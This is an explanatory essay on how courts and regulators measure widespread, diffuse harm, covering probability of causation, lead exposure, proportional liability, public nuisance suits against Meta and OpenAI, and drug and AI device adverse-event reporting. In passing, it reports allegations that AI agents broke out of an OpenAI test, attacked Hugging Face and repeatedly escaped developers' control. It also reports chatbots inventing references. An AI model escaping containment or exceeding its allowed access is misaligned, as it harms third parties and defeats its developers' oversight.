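The formula counts only extra cases, so it misses people who would have fallen ill eventually but fell ill sooner because of the exposure. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins made this objection in the legal literature around 2000, and Green and colleagues list it among the main caveats to the doubling rule.

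The error can be large. Suppose that 10 in 1,000 people develop an illness at the age of 60 and 11 in 1,000 develop it at 61, and that an exposure brings every case forward by exactly one year. Among exposed people, 11 in 1,000 fall ill at 60, so the RR at that age is 1.1 and the formula gives a probability of 9%. But every exposed patient lost a healthy year because of the exposure, so the true probability that it harmed a given patient is 100%.

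Something similar happens when an exposure protects some people while harming others. In the worked example, the chatbot might have caused 50,000 illnesses and prevented 20,000, perhaps by persuading some users to see a doctor early. There would still be 130,000 cases and an RR of 1.3, but the chatbot would have caused 38% of them.

The objection means that an RR below 2 does not show that a product probably left the claimant unharmed. Even with data from a perfect study, the formula gives only the minimum probability of causation for the average case. Courts that dismiss a claim because that probability falls below one half are treating a minimum as an estimate. But the objection gives claimants limited help, because they bear the burden of proof. Green and colleagues write that, for most chronic diseases of adulthood, epidemiological studies cannot distinguish hastened cases from new ones.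 A claimant can therefore show that the court's figure may be too low without being able to supply the right one. Damages would also be smaller for hastened cases, since a company that brought an illness forward by a year owes less than one that caused a lifetime of it. The claim might then concern a small harm to many people rather than a grave injury to a few.

### Lead and air pollution

Researchers can measure this kind of harm without identifying who suffered it. For much of the twentieth century, cars in the United States burned petrol containing lead, which damages children's developing brains. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated how much this had harmed Americans alive in 2015.

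They began with blood tests of 11,616 young children in national surveys from 1976 to 2016. For 1940 to 1975, when there were no such surveys, they estimated children's blood lead from sales of leaded petrol, using the relationship between the two from 1976 to 1993. They then sorted the population into seven bands by childhood blood lead. For each band, they multiplied the number of people by the expected IQ loss, which they took from an earlier study that had pooled data on children in several countries.

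The losses came to 824 million IQ points, or 2.6 per person. As young children, more than 170 million people had blood lead levels above 5 micrograms per decilitre, the level at which US health authorities in 2015 advised doctors to act. People born between 1966 and 1970 lost the most, 5.9 points on average.

The published total, 824,097,690 points, is much more precise than the method allows. The figures for everyone born before the mid-1970s are estimated from petrol sales, and the method may miss some of the lead from paint and pipes. McFarland and colleagues think blood tests understate the loss because they do not capture exposure over a whole childhood. An error of a hundred million points either way would not be surprising, but it would barely change the conclusion.

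Hardly any of those people could prove their loss. Nobody knows what a particular 50-year-old would have scored without lead, and one person's score can vary by two or three points between tests anyway. A claimant born around 1970 couldn't point to unexposed classmates either, since practically every child in the country was above the 2015 threshold. The IQ estimates come from comparing higher doses with lower ones. Reuben, quoted by Duke University, contrasted lead exposure with tearing a shoulder muscle in a car accident, an injury that heals.

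A small average loss can do serious damage at the bottom of the range. According to One United Lancaster, the epidemiologist Sung Kyun Park said that the whole bell curve shifts. IQ tests have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about 2.3% of people score below 70, the usual cut-off for intellectual disability. If lead lowered everyone's score by exactly 2.6 points, about 3.4% would score below 70. The relative risk would then be about 1.5, and the formula would give each of those people a 33% chance that lead put them below 70. All their claims would fail, even though lead would have lowered every claimant's score.

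Air pollution has produced one famous exception. Ella Adoo-Kissi-Debrah, a nine-year-old with severe asthma who lived near a busy road in south-east London, died in February 2013. Her mother fought for a second inquest, and in December 2020 the coroner named exposure to air pollution as a cause of death, the first time this had appeared on a UK death certificate. The evidence was unusually good because Ella had gone to hospital many times, and an expert could compare the dates with readings from pollution monitors near her home.

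In 2018 the committee that advises the UK government on air pollution put the yearly toll at between 28,000 and 36,000 deaths. Even the lower rate implies more than 200,000 deaths between Ella's death and the coroner's ruling, but better investigations could not have identified 200,000 particular victims. In an earlier report, the committee had estimated that pollution cost the population 340,000 years of life in 2008, equivalent to about 29,000 deaths. It thought it more likely that pollution had contributed to as many as 200,000 deaths that year, bringing each forward by about two years on average. This is the problem Greenland and Robins raised, on a national scale. Statisticians can total the lost years, but a coroner has to write a cause on each certificate, and for most of those people heart disease or a stroke would be a reasonable one.

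### Can courts pay for a probability?

Lawyers have proposed several ways to make companies pay for harm like this. The best-known approach that a court has adopted is *market-share liability*, from the California Supreme Court's 1980 decision in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*. Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage. It caused cancer in some of the daughters of women who took it. Many companies had sold DES, and decades later the daughters could not tell which company had made their mothers' pills. The court let them sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market. Each company would pay damages in proportion to its own market share unless it could prove that it had not made the pills in question. A company with 20% of the market would pay $200,000 of a $1 million award, and over many cases would pay for roughly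 the harm it had done.

*Sindell* solves the problem of an unknown defendant, but it assumes that the drug caused the injury. That was reasonable for DES. The typical cancer, a tumour of the vagina, is so rare in young women that the RR is very high, though Tortini points out that it also occurs without the drug and disputes its status as a signature disease. The approach also works best when every company sells the same thing. The medical society in the previous section could not tell which chatbot had invented the references in the archive, and market shares would divide the blame only roughly, since some chatbots invent far more references than others.

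*Proportional liability* deals with the unknown victim. Each claimant receives the full loss multiplied by the probability of causation, whether or not that probability exceeds one half. *Statistics in Toxic Tort Causation* cites a 1982 article in which the legal scholar Richard Delgado proposed going beyond *Sindell* in this way, and notes that courts had not adopted such proposals. The table applies the rule to the worked example, with a hypothetical loss of $100,000 per illness.

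| | RR 1.3 | RR 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Illnesses the chatbot caused | 30,000 | 110,000 |
| Loss it caused | $3 billion | $11 billion |
| Company pays under the usual rule | $0 | $21 billion |
| Company pays under proportional liability | $3 billion | $11 billion |
| Each claimant receives under proportional liability | About $23,000 | About $52,000 |

The company's bill now matches the harm at any RR. David Rosenberg, a Harvard law professor, made the fullest case for this approach in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1984. He proposed that in mass exposure cases courts combine the claims in class actions, hold the company liable for the share of the injuries its product caused, and pay out the money by fixed schedules instead of trying each person's case. He thought this would deter companies better and waste less on lawyers.

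The obvious objection to proportional liability is that it pays the wrong people. At a relative risk of 1.3, the 30,000 people the chatbot harmed receive less than a quarter of their loss, while 100,000 people it did not harm share $2.3 billion. Rosenberg answered that ordinary trials also rest on probabilities, and that evidence about an individual only seems more certain. His answer is persuasive as an argument about deterrence, but it will not satisfy anyone who thinks tort law exists to make wrongdoers compensate the people they wronged.

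British nuclear employers and unions run such a scheme, outside the courts, for radiation workers with cancer. It pays the full amount when the probability that radiation caused the cancer is at least 50%, and smaller shares in steps below that, down to a quarter for a probability between 20% and 30%. A claimant from the worked example, at 23%, would receive a quarter. But the scheme depends on knowing the disease, the worker's recorded dose and how much that dose raises the risk. Scientists have estimated that increase from decades of research, including studies of atomic bomb survivors.

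Nothing comparable exists yet for AI. To apply any of these rules to psychosis, a court would need diagnosed cases among chatbot users and the rate among similar people who don't use chatbots. OpenAI's weekly figure includes neither. As more people use chatbots, non-users become harder to find for comparison, as happened with people unexposed to lead, so researchers may have to rely on differences in how much people use them.

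The statistical evidence of harm to public knowledge is stronger than the legal claim. Zhao and colleagues estimated the excess of false references with the same subtraction that gave the 30,000 extra cases in the worked example. A court could even use market shares to divide that excess among the companies. It would then have to multiply each company's portion by the loss per false reference and award the result to the people harmed, but nobody has established how large that loss is or who those people are.

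## Can lawsuits on behalf of the public reach further?

The medical society would lose because it could sue only over its own losses. American law also lets a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of thousands of others, and lets state officials sue on behalf of the public. These suits can cover much more of the harm, but only if the plaintiff has the right to bring them.

### Who may sue

In a US federal court, a plaintiff needs *standing*, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. The Supreme Court applied this rule strictly in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). A jury had awarded damages to 8,185 people whom TransUnion, a credit bureau, had wrongly labelled as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Court agreed that TransUnion had harmed 1,853 of them by sending their credit reports to businesses during the months the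 case covered. The other 6,332 had the same label in their files, but TransUnion had not sent their reports to businesses in that period. The Court decided five to four that they had no concrete injury and could not claim damages, although Congress had passed a law allowing them to sue.

The false references in PubMed Central raise a similar problem. A reader who spent twenty minutes looking for an invented study has arguably lost something. Most other people who rely on the archive are more like the 6,332, because the error is in a file they depend on but has not yet affected them.

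Federal courts also turn away *generalised grievances*, complaints about a wrong that affects everyone alike. The typical plaintiff is a citizen who objects that the government is not following the law. But a widely shared injury can still be grounds for a lawsuit. In 1998 the Supreme Court allowed a group of voters to sue over a lobbying organisation's undisclosed finances because each of them lacked information that they said the law entitled them to, even though every other voter lacked it too. Even a tiny loss to a hundred million people can therefore get into federal court if it is concrete, but a decline in the reliability of public knowledge probably cannot unless the plaintiffs show how it harmed them in particular.

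These limits come from the US Constitution's provisions on federal courts, so state courts do not have to follow them. A state attorney general enforcing a state law usually does not have to show an injury.

### Class actions

A *class action* lets a few people sue for everyone with a similar claim. This matters for AI because expert evidence about software is expensive. A claimant who might win $100,000 would lose money by spending $200,000 to prove that an algorithm was faulty, but a thousand claimants could share the cost at $200 each.

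A judge must first agree that the claims are similar enough to try together, and AI can make that similarity easier or harder to show. In 2011 the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue Walmart together for sex discrimination, because thousands of managers had decided on pay and promotions at their own discretion. If Walmart had left those decisions to one algorithm, the women could have tested it for bias and pointed to a single cause. Tenants have brought a class action against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords across the United States. The defendants reply that landlords were free to ignore the recommendations, which would mean that many separate decisions set the rents.

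Misleading advice from a chatbot is harder to challenge in a class action than a misleading leaflet. Every customer who gets a bank's leaflet receives the same words, but a chatbot words its advice differently for each customer and may answer the same question differently on a second try, so a court might have to examine the conversations one by one. A class action is easier to bring over something the company did before any conversation started, such as training a model on copyrighted books.

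Legislators can also help by banning the use of certain tools, whatever the result. In *Baker v. CVS*, a job applicant argued that software for assessing video interviews amounted to a lie detector test, which Massachusetts employers may not require. On that theory, everyone who took the interview had the same claim, whether or not they got the job.

### Harm that only a group can prove

Suppose Black creators sue a video platform because its moderation software rejects their videos 20% more often than similar videos by other people. If the software has rejected 1,200 of their videos, about 1,000 would have been rejected anyway and bias caused the other 200. Each rejection has a one in six chance of being due to bias, which is too low for a creator to win alone. This resembles the psychosis example, but here even full access to the software might not settle who was harmed. A court could rerun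 the videos through an unbiased program, but two unbiased programs can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about a particular video, so there may be no correct answer about which 200 rejections bias caused.

Proportional liability would divide the loss from the 200 rejections among the makers of all 1,200 videos. A new law on AI could authorise it, and class actions would be the natural way to carry it out, since the whole group would already be in court.

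Copyright provides another example. Suppose a company unlawfully trained a language model on books by a group of authors, each of whom had written one unsuccessful book. The authors ask for the profit the company made from their work, a claim called *unjust enrichment*. The company shows that leaving out any single book would not have changed the model or its revenue, so each author's share is zero. But leaving out all of the books would have made the model too poor to sell, so the group contributed a great deal even though no single author's contribution is measurable.

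Smuha's claim that societal harm exceeds the sum of individual harms was hard to defend. Here the total does exceed the sum of the individual amounts, by simple arithmetic, but the dispute is over money and the people with a claim to it are identifiable authors. American law has no general rule that gives a group a claim when none of its members has one. Courts have some freedom to create such a rule for unjust enrichment, because that area of law is flexible, but elsewhere legislators would probably have to do it.

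Both examples depend on a list of people who each had a video rejected or a book copied. A similar list for damage to the reliability of medical research would have to include everyone, and most of those people would have the same difficulty as the 6,332.

### Public nuisance

A *public nuisance* is an unreasonable interference with a right that belongs to the general public. Blocking a road is a traditional example. Pollution is also a public nuisance if it kills the fish in a river where anyone may fish, even if hardly anybody was planning to go fishing. If it only stops fifty landowners from using the water on their own land, they have private claims instead. Of the claims that American courts regularly hear, public nuisance probably comes closest to recognising harm to a shared good.

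The usual remedy is *abatement*, an order to stop the nuisance and clean it up. Public officials normally bring these suits. A private person can generally sue only after suffering a *special injury*, one different in kind from everyone else's.

States and cities have tried to extend public nuisance to harmful products, with mixed results. In the opioid cases, they argued that drug makers, distributors and pharmacies had flooded communities with addictive painkillers. Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson in 2021, ruling that nuisance law did not cover the marketing of a lawful product. Ohio's Supreme Court held in 2024 that the state's product liability statute barred such claims, which undid a $650 million award against pharmacy chains. In West Virginia, a federal judge rejected a claim by the city of Huntington and its county in 2022, and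 an appeals court revived it in 2025. Companies still agreed to opioid settlements worth more than $50 billion in total, even though the legal basis for the claims was uncertain.

### The school districts

School districts across the US are using public nuisance and other claims against social media companies. Breathitt County, a small district in Kentucky, was due to go to trial first, in June 2026. According to Bloomberg's *Social Media Giants to Pay $27 Million in School Suit Accord* (2026), the companies settled that case for about $27 million. Meta paid $9 million, Snap and TikTok $8 million each, and YouTube a little over $2 million. More than 1,300 other districts have similar suits pending.

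The payment is 8% more than the district's $25 million annual budget. Breathitt has fewer than 2,000 pupils, so the payment comes to at least $13,500 each. The district had asked for more than $60 million, mostly for mental health programmes and lessons on the dangers of the internet. Its superintendent estimated that he spent about a fifth of his working time on problems related to social media. A former high school principal told Bloomberg that her two assistant principals had spent at least half of theirs.

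School cases can count more diffuse harm than individual suits because they include staff time and counselling, which are costs to an institution that no pupil could have claimed. But lawyers negotiated the $27 million, and no court checked it against the district's records. It also leaves out whatever pupils failed to learn while their teachers were dealing with phones. Other districts may not get as far. In November a California appeals court turned away four districts, though in a separate group of cases under that state's law.

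### Meta in New Mexico

New Mexico's suit against Meta has gone furthest. In March 2026, a jury ordered the company to pay $375 million for misleading young people about the safety of its platforms. According to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the judge had told jurors to count the people under 18 in the state who used a platform because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if it had. The jurors counted 75,000 violations, regardless of whether those young people had been harmed, and applied the maximum penalty of $5,000 to each.

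In May, Judge Bryan Biedscheid held a second trial, without a jury, on whether Meta had created a public nuisance. He ruled in August that it had and ordered it to pay a further $567 million into an abatement fund.

Some of the state's evidence would usually fail in an individual suit. Zachary Ward, an expert in health science, used a 2023 survey of the state's school pupils to estimate that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health problem they would not have had without social media. Among children with at least one mental health problem, the proportion was 21%. A teenager who sued with only that figure would lose, but the state did not have to identify the teenagers harmed, because it was suing over the rate.

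The estimate is open to serious doubt. It is hard to tell from a survey taken at one time whether social media makes teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers use it more, and Ward could adjust only for factors the survey recorded. He also drew on published research, and another of the state's experts, Jean Twenge, testified that most studies following teenagers over time found that social media use led to depression. Meta's experts answered that the research does not definitively establish cause, but Biedscheid thought they had taken too narrow a view of the evidence. He also wrote that the probable effects of Meta's design choices would have been enough even without the percentages, so it is unclear how much the statistics contributed to the result.

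Ward's figures cover social media in general, and more American teenagers use YouTube and TikTok daily than Instagram. Biedscheid held that Meta was liable anyway because it had contributed substantially to the harm, and that the state's other problems, such as poverty and violence, did not excuse the company.

Meta also argued that nuisance law protects public rights, such as access to clean air or water, and that nobody has a public right to healthy social media. At trial it had compared itself to a factory, which a court can order to stop polluting but not to close. Biedscheid used the comparison against the company, writing that the pollution had spread beyond the platforms to families, schools, hospitals and the police. A psychiatrist described children in crisis sleeping in emergency room hallways until a bed became free. A police commander said that officers needed a warrant to open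 about three-quarters of the child exploitation reports they received from Meta, because nobody at the company had read them first. Most of the reports proved useless.

This evidence concerns the capacity of public institutions, but it shows overloaded services rather than the slow loss of expertise that researchers fear from AI.

The $567 million covers the cost of repair, and none of it compensates children for having been ill. Treatment accounts for $420 million and screening for $90 million, with the rest going to prevention, referrals and administration. The state's experts had designed a 15-year plan priced at $3.7 billion, according to MLex's *Meta says New Mexico's $3.7bn mental health remedy exceeds court's authority*. Biedscheid cut the plan to five years, reduced the amount to reflect other companies' share of the blame, and refused to make Meta pay for new clinics.

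An earlier case shows why the state could not easily have asked for more. New Mexico sued General Electric over polluted groundwater. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court quotes the federal judge in that case, who held that to win damages for nuisance the state had to prove a loss of its own, separate from the public's loss of clean water. For the public's loss, which was the reason for suing, the state might be able to get only a cleanup order. So even when the law recognises harm to a shared good, it tends to count the cost of repairing it and not the value of what people lost.

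KSL's *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico* reports that Meta will appeal. The company can afford to lose. The two sums together come to less than six days of its 2025 profit, which was about $60 billion according to Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026).

### The states against OpenAI

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists claims of deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The state wants penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, damages, an injunction, and the surrender of profits. It is also suing Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, personally.

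Much of the harm alleged in Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI consists of individual tragedies. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that the state cites Adam Raine's suicide and the Florida State University shooting. But the Florida Attorney General also alleges that ChatGPT causes "behavioral addiction and cognitive harm". If many people now think a little less well because they use a chatbot, few of them could sue over it, but a state could. Florida would still have to show that the effect exists and how large it is.

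Eight more states sued OpenAI in October. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The examples again involve suicide, violence, delusions and dangerous medical advice. As with the $375 million in New Mexico, such a claim depends on what the company told the public, and a state can win by proving deception without proving how many people fell ill.

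California's suit, filed in November, concerns an incident in July, when AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a test at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law.

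Hugging Face could sue for its own losses because it is an identifiable victim of an incident with a known date and suspect. The state is concerned with everyone else, and argues that governments, businesses and ordinary internet users should not have to pay to protect themselves from the defendant's experiments. These costs are real, but they are widely spread and hard to separate from the cost of defending against human hackers, which people would have to pay anyway. The state is asking for penalties and an order to make testing safer, neither of which requires it to add up those costs.

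### Four nonprofits and a lost sum of money

On 12 November four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. They are Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy organisation, the Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI. Their complaint, Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, describes agents that hacked into outside systems and quotes company leaders on the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. Claims Journal reports that the groups want to block further development of the most advanced models. They are asking for an injunction but not damages, which private plaintiffs cannot get under this law.

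The alleged harm is diffuse, since it is a risk to everyone alive and most of it has not happened. But the groups must still have suffered a loss of their own. Until 2004, anyone could sue under California's Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the public. Some lawyers used it to extract settlements from small businesses over trivial violations, so voters passed Proposition 64, which limits private suits to plaintiffs who have lost money or property because of the unfair practice.

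An advocacy group can meet this requirement by spending staff time on the problem. In 2023 California's Supreme Court allowed a doctors' association to sue an insurer because its employees had spent working hours countering the insurer's policy, separately from preparing the lawsuit. (The US Supreme Court took a much stricter view of federal standing a year later, in a case about an abortion drug.) Public Citizen might show that it moved staff from other campaigns to deal with runaway agents. The Alliance for Secure AI could find this harder, because warning about AI is already its purpose and doing so is not obviously a loss.

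If the groups meet this requirement, they may get into court over the loss of a few hundred staff hours, while the harm they want to prevent includes the end of humanity. The court would not have to put a figure on either. Under one of the tests for an unfair practice, a judge weighs the harm against the benefits, which would allow a very broad view of the harm. But California judges may decline to decide such claims if that would mean settling complex economic policy, and the companies will surely ask the judge to do so here.

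### What a state could recover for false references

If California's attorney general took over the medical society's claim and sued a chatbot maker over the references in PubMed Central, the state would not need an injury of its own. Because it would be seeking repair and penalties, the rule against pure economic loss would no longer be an obstacle. If the court followed Biedscheid on causation, the state would have to show that the company contributed substantially to the problem, but would not have to trace any particular reference to it. The hardest step would be establishing a public right. Everyone depends on medical research, much as everyone depends on clean rivers, but a court that recognised a right to a reliable scientific literature would probably be the first to do so. The court would also have to consider whether the claim was really an attack on speech.

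The amount would depend on the remedy. If an editor needed two hours at $100 an hour to correct each of the 2,810 papers that the Columbia team identified, abatement would cost $562,000. California also allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If the court treated each of the 4,046 false references as a violation, the maximum would be about $10.1 million. Neither figure depends on how many readers the references misled or whether any patient received worse treatment.

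Penalties are an especially loose measure of harm. Kentucky told a federal judge that it was seeking $40 billion in civil penalties from Meta, Bloomberg reports. That is more than a hundred times what the New Mexico jury awarded, though Kentucky has only about twice as many people as New Mexico. Abatement is closer to a real cost, but it works only where somebody knows how to repair the damage. An editor can correct a paper for a few hundred dollars, but it is much less clear what a court would order a company to pay for if the damage were a general loss of trust in journals.

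Suits on behalf of the public can therefore make companies pay for all three forms of diffuse harm, which individual claims cannot do. So far, the New Mexico fund is the only sum based on a judge's estimate of what a widespread harm will cost, and that estimate covers five years of repairs in one state.

### Are courts the right place?

The main objection to these suits is that they ask judges to make general policy. A judge hears only from the parties, while a legislature can consult everyone a rule would affect, and voters can remove legislators who get it wrong. Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected the opioid claim partly on these grounds, holding that nuisance law deals with local problems and should not be used to regulate an industry. A settlement can be worse, because a few lawyers negotiate it in private. The public learned how much each company had paid Breathitt County only through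 Kentucky's open records law.

Biedscheid accepted much of this objection, although he ruled for New Mexico. He thought checking users' ages was the key to making the platforms safe, but left broader solutions to legislators and regulators. A federal privacy law limits what data companies can collect from young children, and he had no power over the phone service providers and app stores that might help. He adopted measures Meta had proposed, calling them "far from ideal or sufficient". He also declined to ban endless scrolling and autoplay, even though he found they harmed teenagers, because a ban that applied only to Meta would have damaged its business unreasonably and might have violated its right to free speech.

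Defenders of the suits can reply that legislatures had years to act on social media and mostly did not. Trials also bring out evidence that legislators may never see, including Meta's internal research on how vulnerable teenagers were to its products. New Mexico's legislature put nuisance into a statute in 1963, so judges did not invent it for these suits. Some of what Biedscheid ordered was well within a court's abilities, such as barring Meta's AI chatbots from romantic or sexualised conversations with anyone under 18 in the state.

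The reply is strongest when one company can fix the problem, as Meta can with its own chatbots. Public knowledge is harder to protect this way. A judge could order OpenAI to check every reference that ChatGPT produces, but an author who found the checks slow could switch to another chatbot that invents them.

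## Why do adverse-event reports miss gradual and common harms?

Drug regulators can learn of harm long before anybody sues. A report to them needs only a suspicion, so a case that would fail in court can still count. Reports are good at revealing rare and striking reactions, but they are poor at revealing a modest rise in a common problem, where nobody can prove harm in any single patient.

### From a suspicion to a database

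Regulators call the system *spontaneous reporting* because it depends on people choosing to report. According to *The Public's Stake in Adverse Event Reporting*, from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), hospitals, practitioners and patients in the United States can report to the agency, which regulates medicines and medical devices, or to the manufacturer. Suppose a woman has a heart attack two months after starting a new painkiller. To report it, her doctor has to suspect the painkiller, even though her age or smoking would explain the heart attack just as well, and then find time to fill in a form.

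The FDA used to process about 6 million reports a year in seven databases, which it began merging in March 2026. The merger makes the reports easier to search but does not change what companies must submit, as the law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026).

Most suspected harms are never reported. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein et al., 2026) cites an estimate that more than 90% of serious drug reactions go unreported. Medical device reporting has similar problems. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* (Kale, Dattani et al., 2024) says that staff often fail to connect an event with the device, don't know how to report it, or work in places where nobody reports.

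The reports that do arrive lack a *denominator*, the number of people who used the product. Fifty reports of liver failure would be alarming if 10,000 people had taken a drug, and might mean nothing if 10 million had. The regulator also can't tell whether fifty reports represent fifty cases or a thousand. The FDA warns users that they cannot calculate how often an event occurs from its database. They can't calculate relative risk either, because the reports contain no information on people who took a drug and stayed well, as *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* explains.

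### The proportional reporting ratio

Since analysts cannot compare users with non-users, they compare reports with other reports. The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) is the share of a product's reports that mention an event, divided by the share of all other products' reports that mention it:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

Here *a* is the number of reports that link the product to the event, and *b* is the number of other reports about the product. *c* and *d* are the corresponding numbers for all other products.

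Suppose a regulator has 400 reports about one drug, of which 20 mention liver failure, and 100,000 reports about all other drugs, of which 1,000 mention it. The shares are 5% and 1%, so the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 5. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) gives a common rule, which is to look further when the PRR is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and a statistical test makes chance an unlikely explanation. This drug easily meets all three conditions.

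A drug can have a PRR of 5 for liver failure without making liver failure five times as likely. Doctors might report liver failure more readily for a new drug, or the drug might cause so few other problems that liver failure makes up a large share of its reports. Cutroneo and colleagues found that studies comparing such ratios with real risks showed only weak to moderate correlations. They want clinicians to read the individual reports before anyone treats a high ratio as a sign of danger.

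The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) works badly for common outcomes. Suppose a drug has 400 reports in the usual proportions, then harms 20 more people whose doctors all report it. If the event normally makes up 1% of reports, the count rises from 4 to 24 out of 420 and the PRR is 5.7. If it normally makes up 10%, the count rises from 40 to 60 out of 420 and the PRR is 1.4, which is below the threshold. In practice the gap would be wider, because doctors are less likely to suspect a drug when a patient has an illness they see every week.

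Comparing adverse-event reports across products can also miss harm from a product that nearly everyone uses. Suppose a popular chatbot doubled the rate of insomnia among its users, and nearly every patient in the country used it. Insomnia would become more common in reports about blood pressure pills, antidepressants and other products, because the people taking them also use the chatbot. If insomnia's share of reports rose from 1% to 2% for every product, each product's proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which compares its share with that of other products, would still be 1.

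A fault that all competing products share goes unnoticed for the same reason. If 30% of the complaints a regulator received about each chatbot concerned invented references, comparing the chatbots would show nothing unusual about any of them.

### Vioxx

The painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) is the standard historical test case. It went on sale in 1999, mainly for arthritis, and more than 80 million people took it before Merck withdrew it in September 2004 because it caused heart attacks and strokes.

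The first strong warning about Vioxx came from a trial. In 2000, researchers comparing it with an older painkiller, naproxen, found that 0.5% of the Vioxx patients had heart attacks, against 0.1% of the naproxen patients. The initial explanation was that naproxen protected the heart. Vioxx's label gained a warning in 2002, and in September 2004 a trial comparing Vioxx with a placebo ruled out the naproxen explanation.

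In *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018) reconstructed when reports alone would have linked Vioxx to heart attacks. In the World Health Organization's global database, the first report naming Vioxx as the suspected cause of a heart attack dates from the last quarter of 2003. A statistic similar to the PRR crossed its threshold a year later, after the drug's withdrawal. The database eventually held 2,422 such reports, about 93% of which were sent in after the withdrawal but concerned heart attacks that happened before it.

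Patadia and colleagues also examined medical records covering 30 million people in four European countries. Doctors record a heart attack whether or not they suspect a drug, and the same records show which drugs each patient was taking. These data gave a relative risk of 4.5 by the third quarter of 2000, four years before the reports showed a signal. That early estimate rests on few cases, since the records show only 49 heart attacks among Vioxx users that year, and it was not adjusted for other differences between patients. The estimate later settled at around 2.

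*Reverse translation of adverse event reports* found that heart attacks were about 18 times over-represented among American reports on Vioxx, but that figure includes reports from years when the danger was widely publicized. Doctors filed most of the early reports. After the 2000 trial, the number of reports from doctors held steady while reports from lawyers grew substantially. Reports can therefore pile up because a danger is already well known, by which time the regulator no longer needs them.

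Moslemzadeh and colleagues analyzed British general practice records for one drug in two ways. Current users had an 18% higher risk of heart attack, stroke or heart failure than people who had stopped, and the difference became clear three years after the launch. When the researchers compared each patient's last three months before the event with earlier periods in the same patient's life, the risk was 83% higher, and the increase was detectable after two years. The two estimates differ widely for the same drug and records. Neither reaches the doubling of risk that some US courts require.

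Hospital admissions show a similar pattern. *The Tell-Tale Heart* reports that hospital stays for heart attacks rose by 18.5% while Vioxx was on sale and closely tracked prescriptions of Vioxx and a related drug, but stays for appendicitis and pneumonia did not. Cardiologists adopted a more sensitive definition of a heart attack in 2000, however, which may account for part of the rise.

The FDA scientist David Graham led the best-known attempt to measure the damage, *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005). His team used the records of Kaiser Permanente, a California health insurer and hospital group, and found that high doses of Vioxx roughly tripled the risk of heart attack and sudden cardiac death. They estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Moslemzadeh and colleagues suggest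 a worldwide figure of 1.3 million heart attacks and strokes, but this is probably too high because they apply the excess risk from a long trial to all 80 million users, including people who took the drug for a few weeks. The 2,422 reports in the global database equal less than 3% of even the lowest of these estimates.

### Medical devices that use AI

In the United States, manufacturers of medical devices must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would probably cause either if they happened again. The FDA has collected these reports in a database called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 823 devices with AI functions and found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023.

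They write that fewer than five AI devices account for more than 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. In their own breakdown, however, the four most-reported types of product account for 776 of the 943 reports, or 82%. Either way, the reports are concentrated, and two products, a system for identifying bacteria and an app-based blood glucose monitor, account for 594 of them. These products aren't necessarily the most dangerous, because nobody knows how often people used each device, and their makers may be more conscientious about reporting.

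About 91% of the reports describe malfunctions, and only two describe deaths. Both deaths involved users of the glucose monitor, and neither report suggested that the device was responsible. One injury involved a patient whose heart scan had wrongly come back clear, and the manufacturer traced the error to a human analyst.

None of the reports give the location of the event, almost a third give no date, and 73% do not show whether the person reporting was a health professional. Reports on other devices have smaller gaps. These omissions matter a great deal for AI because a program that works well in one hospital may work badly in another.

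Some faults show up only across many patients, and better forms would not solve this larger problem. Suppose a program gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient is healthy. The program may still be right, since one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gives the same 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is clearly wrong, but no one could tell this from a single patient's case.

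Babic and colleagues describe several faults of this kind. In *concept drift*, the relationship between patients' characteristics and their illnesses changes, so what the program learned no longer holds. In *covariate shift*, the patient population changes, as when a hospital uses a program developed on obese younger men to assess thinner older men. A program can also be biased and perform well overall but much worse for a particular racial group.

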